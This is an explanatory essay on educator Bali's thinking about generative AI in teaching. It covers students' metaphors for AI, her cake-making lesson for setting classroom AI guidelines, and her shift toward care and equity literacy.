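One of Atef's classmates said "AI is stupid" during a group writing project. Bali assumed the classmate meant that AI makes mistakes, but the classmate had told Atef that God gave people minds to think with, so why rely on AI? Bali considered this the stronger objection. People who reject AI because of its errors may change their minds when it improves, but improvement is irrelevant to someone who refuses to hand over their thinking. She was unsure what history suggests. People still enjoy chess even though computers beat the champions, but most have stopped doing complex sums by hand since calculators became common.

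The distinction also applies to some of Bali's own statements. She told Stachowiak in 2024 that people who push AI to its limits will see it break down, and that she had almost never seen a good student paper written entirely by AI. She added that she might be wrong "in 5 years' time or 1 month's time". AI systems have become much more capable since then, so this part of her case is out of date. Her arguments about accountability, and about what students lose when they skip the work, do not depend on AI doing that work badly.

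The comparison of AI to a cane troubled Atef, who is blind. He argued that people who make this comparison treat a cane as a sign of deficiency that compensates for a broken body. He sees a cane as an instrument of independence, and he follows the social model of disability, in which the barriers lie in society and not in the person. He does not reject AI as an aid, and uses an app that describes images. Bali's objection was that a person can rely on a cane to get around, whereas AI makes things up.

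Bali's objection would weaken if AI became reliable, as would the complaint about errors that she had questioned, but Atef's objection would still hold. His argument depends on what speakers mean by the comparison, though, and someone might choose the cane because it gives its user independence. Atef and Bali acknowledged that they could not fully determine speakers' values without formal interviews.

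When Egyptian high school students called AI "my big brother", Bali thought of the surveillance state in George Orwell's *1984*. She learned by asking that they meant an older brother who knows more and looks out for them, which worried her for a different reason.

Bali was perhaps too quick to dismiss the fears of undergraduates who called AI a "job stealer". She had them consult an AI system about their future profession, then interview a professor and a practitioner. Almost all the interviewees said AI would probably not replace them entirely, but most students remained afraid. Bali attributed their fear to media stories and called it "perhaps irrational". But the students were worried about entry-level jobs, and reassurance from people with established careers does not show that those jobs are safe.

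### The cake-making lesson

Bali's best-known teaching activity on AI began in a conversation with a cousin who works in human resources, about the skills that new graduates might lack. Bali asked whether staff at the cousin's workplace needed to bake from scratch, or whether a cake mix would sometimes do. On 24 April 2023 she asked her followers on Twitter and Instagram the same question. She later published the activity as a lesson plan, *Cake-Making Analogy for Setting Generative AI Guidelines/Ethics*.

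The teacher first asks students when they would bake a cake from scratch, use a mix, go to a bakery or buy a Twinkie, a mass-produced American snack cake. The class then discusses AI in relation to an assignment, such as an essay on Muhammad Ali Pasha's reforms in a history course.

- Baking from scratch means reading the sources, working out an argument and writing the essay without AI.
- Using a cake mix means asking AI for an outline, then finding the evidence and writing the paragraphs oneself.
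- Buying from a bakery means working closely with AI on the whole essay, directing and correcting it until the result is good.
- Buying the Twinkie means submitting the first answer to the first prompt, possibly with the boxer in it.

The bakery essay may well be better than the one from scratch, so the class can't judge by quality alone and has to ask what the assignment is for. If the course teaches students to build an argument from sources, even a ready-made outline takes away part of the exercise, because deciding what comes first and what follows from it is part of arguing. If the students are designing an exhibition and need a short background text, the writing is only one part of the work, like the cake at a tea party, and a mix may be enough.

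The lesson also covers why students take shortcuts. They may lack time, skill or ingredients, or expect a harsh judge. For the history essay, the remedy might be a later deadline or a class on reading old documents. Bali ends by having the students help write the rules.

In spring 2023, her own students decided that they could use AI without disclosure for chores such as formatting references and for summarising readings, provided they did not copy the summaries into their work. They and Bali agreed to cite any AI text used word for word, check facts against credible sources and discuss whether deadlines were reasonable.

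The rule on summaries does not stop a student from reading a summary of a chapter and then citing the chapter in the essay. Bali later criticised a similar case, in which an academic discovered a paper that cited, and described at length, an article attributed to her that she had never written. For Bali, the main fault was citing something without reading it, rather than failing to disclose the use of AI.

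The analogy also barely covers where the ingredients come from. Bali took up that problem in a 2024 post for the LSE blog, "When it comes to AI, is transparency enough?" A student who credits ChatGPT is honest about using the tool, but the people whose ideas it rephrased still get no credit. Her example was Tema Okun's work on white supremacy culture. Okun has since written that she dislikes how people use that work, but readers who encounter her ideas only through a chatbot may never learn this.

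Bali also uses the lesson with instructors, partly to explain why different disciplines need different rules. Gupta and colleagues also concluded that guidelines for a whole institution are hard to write. The American University in Cairo was still working on this in October 2026, when its *Faculty Develop a Student-Centered Approach to AI Guidelines* described instructors testing whether one set of guidelines could work across disciplines.

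### Care, equity and freedom

After about a year and a half of advising instructors to test and redesign their assignments, Bali decided she had started in the wrong place. She had often seen teachers copy a technique without understanding it. In think-pair-share, students are supposed to think alone, talk to a partner and then report to the class, but some instructors left almost no time for thinking or did the reporting themselves. Telling such teachers to base assessment on real experience would achieve little unless they believed people learn from experience. Bali now asks teachers to begin with their beliefs about learning and decide about AI from there. She accepts that two people with the same values may reach different decisions.

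She set out the change in slides titled "Critical AI Literacy is Not Enough: Introducing Care Literacy, Equity Literacy & Teaching Philosophies". Stachowiak's podcast, Teaching in Higher Ed, listed them among the resources for the November 2024 interview. Knowing about AI does not give a teacher the concern for students that Bali had described in her earlier work on equity and care. A teacher may know, for example, that AI detectors are unreliable, especially with non-native speakers of English, and still treat every student as a suspect.

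Downes went further in a comment on one of Bali's presentations. He wrote that "we're beyond talking" about literacy, though he agreed with her that an ethical approach to AI means learning about more than AI and requires an ethics of care. They differ mainly over whether the word "literacy" still covers the subject. Downes doubted that it did, while Bali kept the word and added new literacies.

The webinar slides show how Bali combines these ideas. The title slide is dated January 2025, but she cites papers published later that year, so the webinar probably took place in January 2026. She asked teachers what they were grieving because of AI and what makes students turn to it as a shortcut. She also argued against "AI shaming", whether of people who are excited about AI despite its ethical problems or of people who reject it despite its potential.

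She offered a grid, similar to the equity-care matrix, for making practical decisions. One axis is whether a practice improves or harms learning, and the other is whether it is equitable. She put question marks after paper exams, oral assessment and AI feedback, and told participants to fill in their own grids, since the answers depend on context. An oral exam, for instance, may test understanding well but disadvantage a student who speaks English slowly.

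In her own course, Bali lets students try AI widely and asks them to report whether it helped. She told Stachowiak that in a class of 20, some found it useful for outlining and others for brainstorming, and the uses that disappointed them also varied, so she saw no reason to prescribe a particular use. In a post that Downes quoted approvingly, she wrote, "I just ask for transparency". She reported that her students were improving, by which she meant that they had become "better judges of what appropriate use looks like", not that they could prompt AI to do more of their work.

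This is a teacher's impression of students who had also studied critical AI literacy with her, so the freedom may not have been what helped. Students who know their teacher values restraint also have a reason to say they use AI with restraint. Atef saw less restraint among his classmates. For a literature review in autumn 2023, his partner handed over a section without engaging with Atef's, assuming that AI or another tool would join the two. Atef and Bali still recommend trusting students. They argue that students will use AI whatever the rules are, and that a teacher can never be certain who has followed them.
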